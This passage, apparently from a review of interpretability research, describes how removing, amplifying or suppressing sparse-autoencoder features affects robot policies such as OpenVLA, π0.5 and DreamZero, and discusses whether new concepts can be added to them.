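Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, removed features one at a time. They selected features whose activity changed at important moments, such as when the gripper closed, and compared them with random ones:

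| Where they removed a feature | Normal success | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action-producing part | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

The ranges cover four layers. Neither result for π0.5 resembles what erasing a word channel should do. Removing a feature from the vision-language part did almost nothing, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Grant and colleagues likewise found that removing one feature often had no effect. Removing a single selected feature from the action-producing part made the robot fail at nearly everything. Jin and colleagues also found that success fell by nearly the same amount on the tasks they had selected a feature for and on other tasks, so these features seem to support movement in general.

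Gentler changes had more specific effects. Amplifying either of two features by 50% made π0.5 lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher without failing the task. The researchers had picked one of these features at random, so finding it did not require their selection method.

Attributes were harder to control. Jin and colleagues trained a real robot to approach either red or yellow chips on command. Suppressing some of the model's features moved the arm farther from the chips it was supposed to approach, but the researchers could not reliably choose which colour it went to. In the Dual-Attention agent, by contrast, swapping the "red" and "yellow" channels should be enough to make the agent go to the other colour.

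The autoencoder can also miss information a policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activity in OpenVLA's last layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to 35%, although the reconstruction captured over 99% of the variation. In π0.5, the same replacement did little harm.

### Adding a concept the model lacks

All of these edits strengthen, weaken or exchange concepts that the model already has. A sparse autoencoder describes activity that the model already produces, so it can't supply a feature for an object that the model doesn't represent. Adding one would require inserting a new direction that the later layers can use correctly. The Dual-Attention agent's policy can use a new channel because every channel contributes to the map in the same way. The features in π0.5 don't follow such a rule, and none of these steering experiments tested adding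 a new feature.

The nearest attempt at adding a new concept combined known behaviours. Grant and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li blended π0's internal representations of two instructions and got the robot to chain the two behaviours into a new task.

Features can also help researchers choose what a model learns. The work on multi-dimensional features found one in π0.5 that activates when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers then retrained the model so that it did not learn from the 1.38% of the data where this feature was active. The new model took several times as long to reopen a gripper that had closed too early, but it still completed its normal task every time. The researchers used this method to remove a behaviour and did not try to add one.

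Adding something new to these models has so far required more training. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on 12 minutes of video of people performing tasks that were missing from its robot data, with no record of robot movements. This and a similar test using 20 minutes of video from another robot improved its scores on those tasks by over 42% in relative terms. That is little data for new behaviours, which a detector could not have supplied. But unlike attaching a detector to the Dual-Attention agent, such training may disturb what the model could already do.
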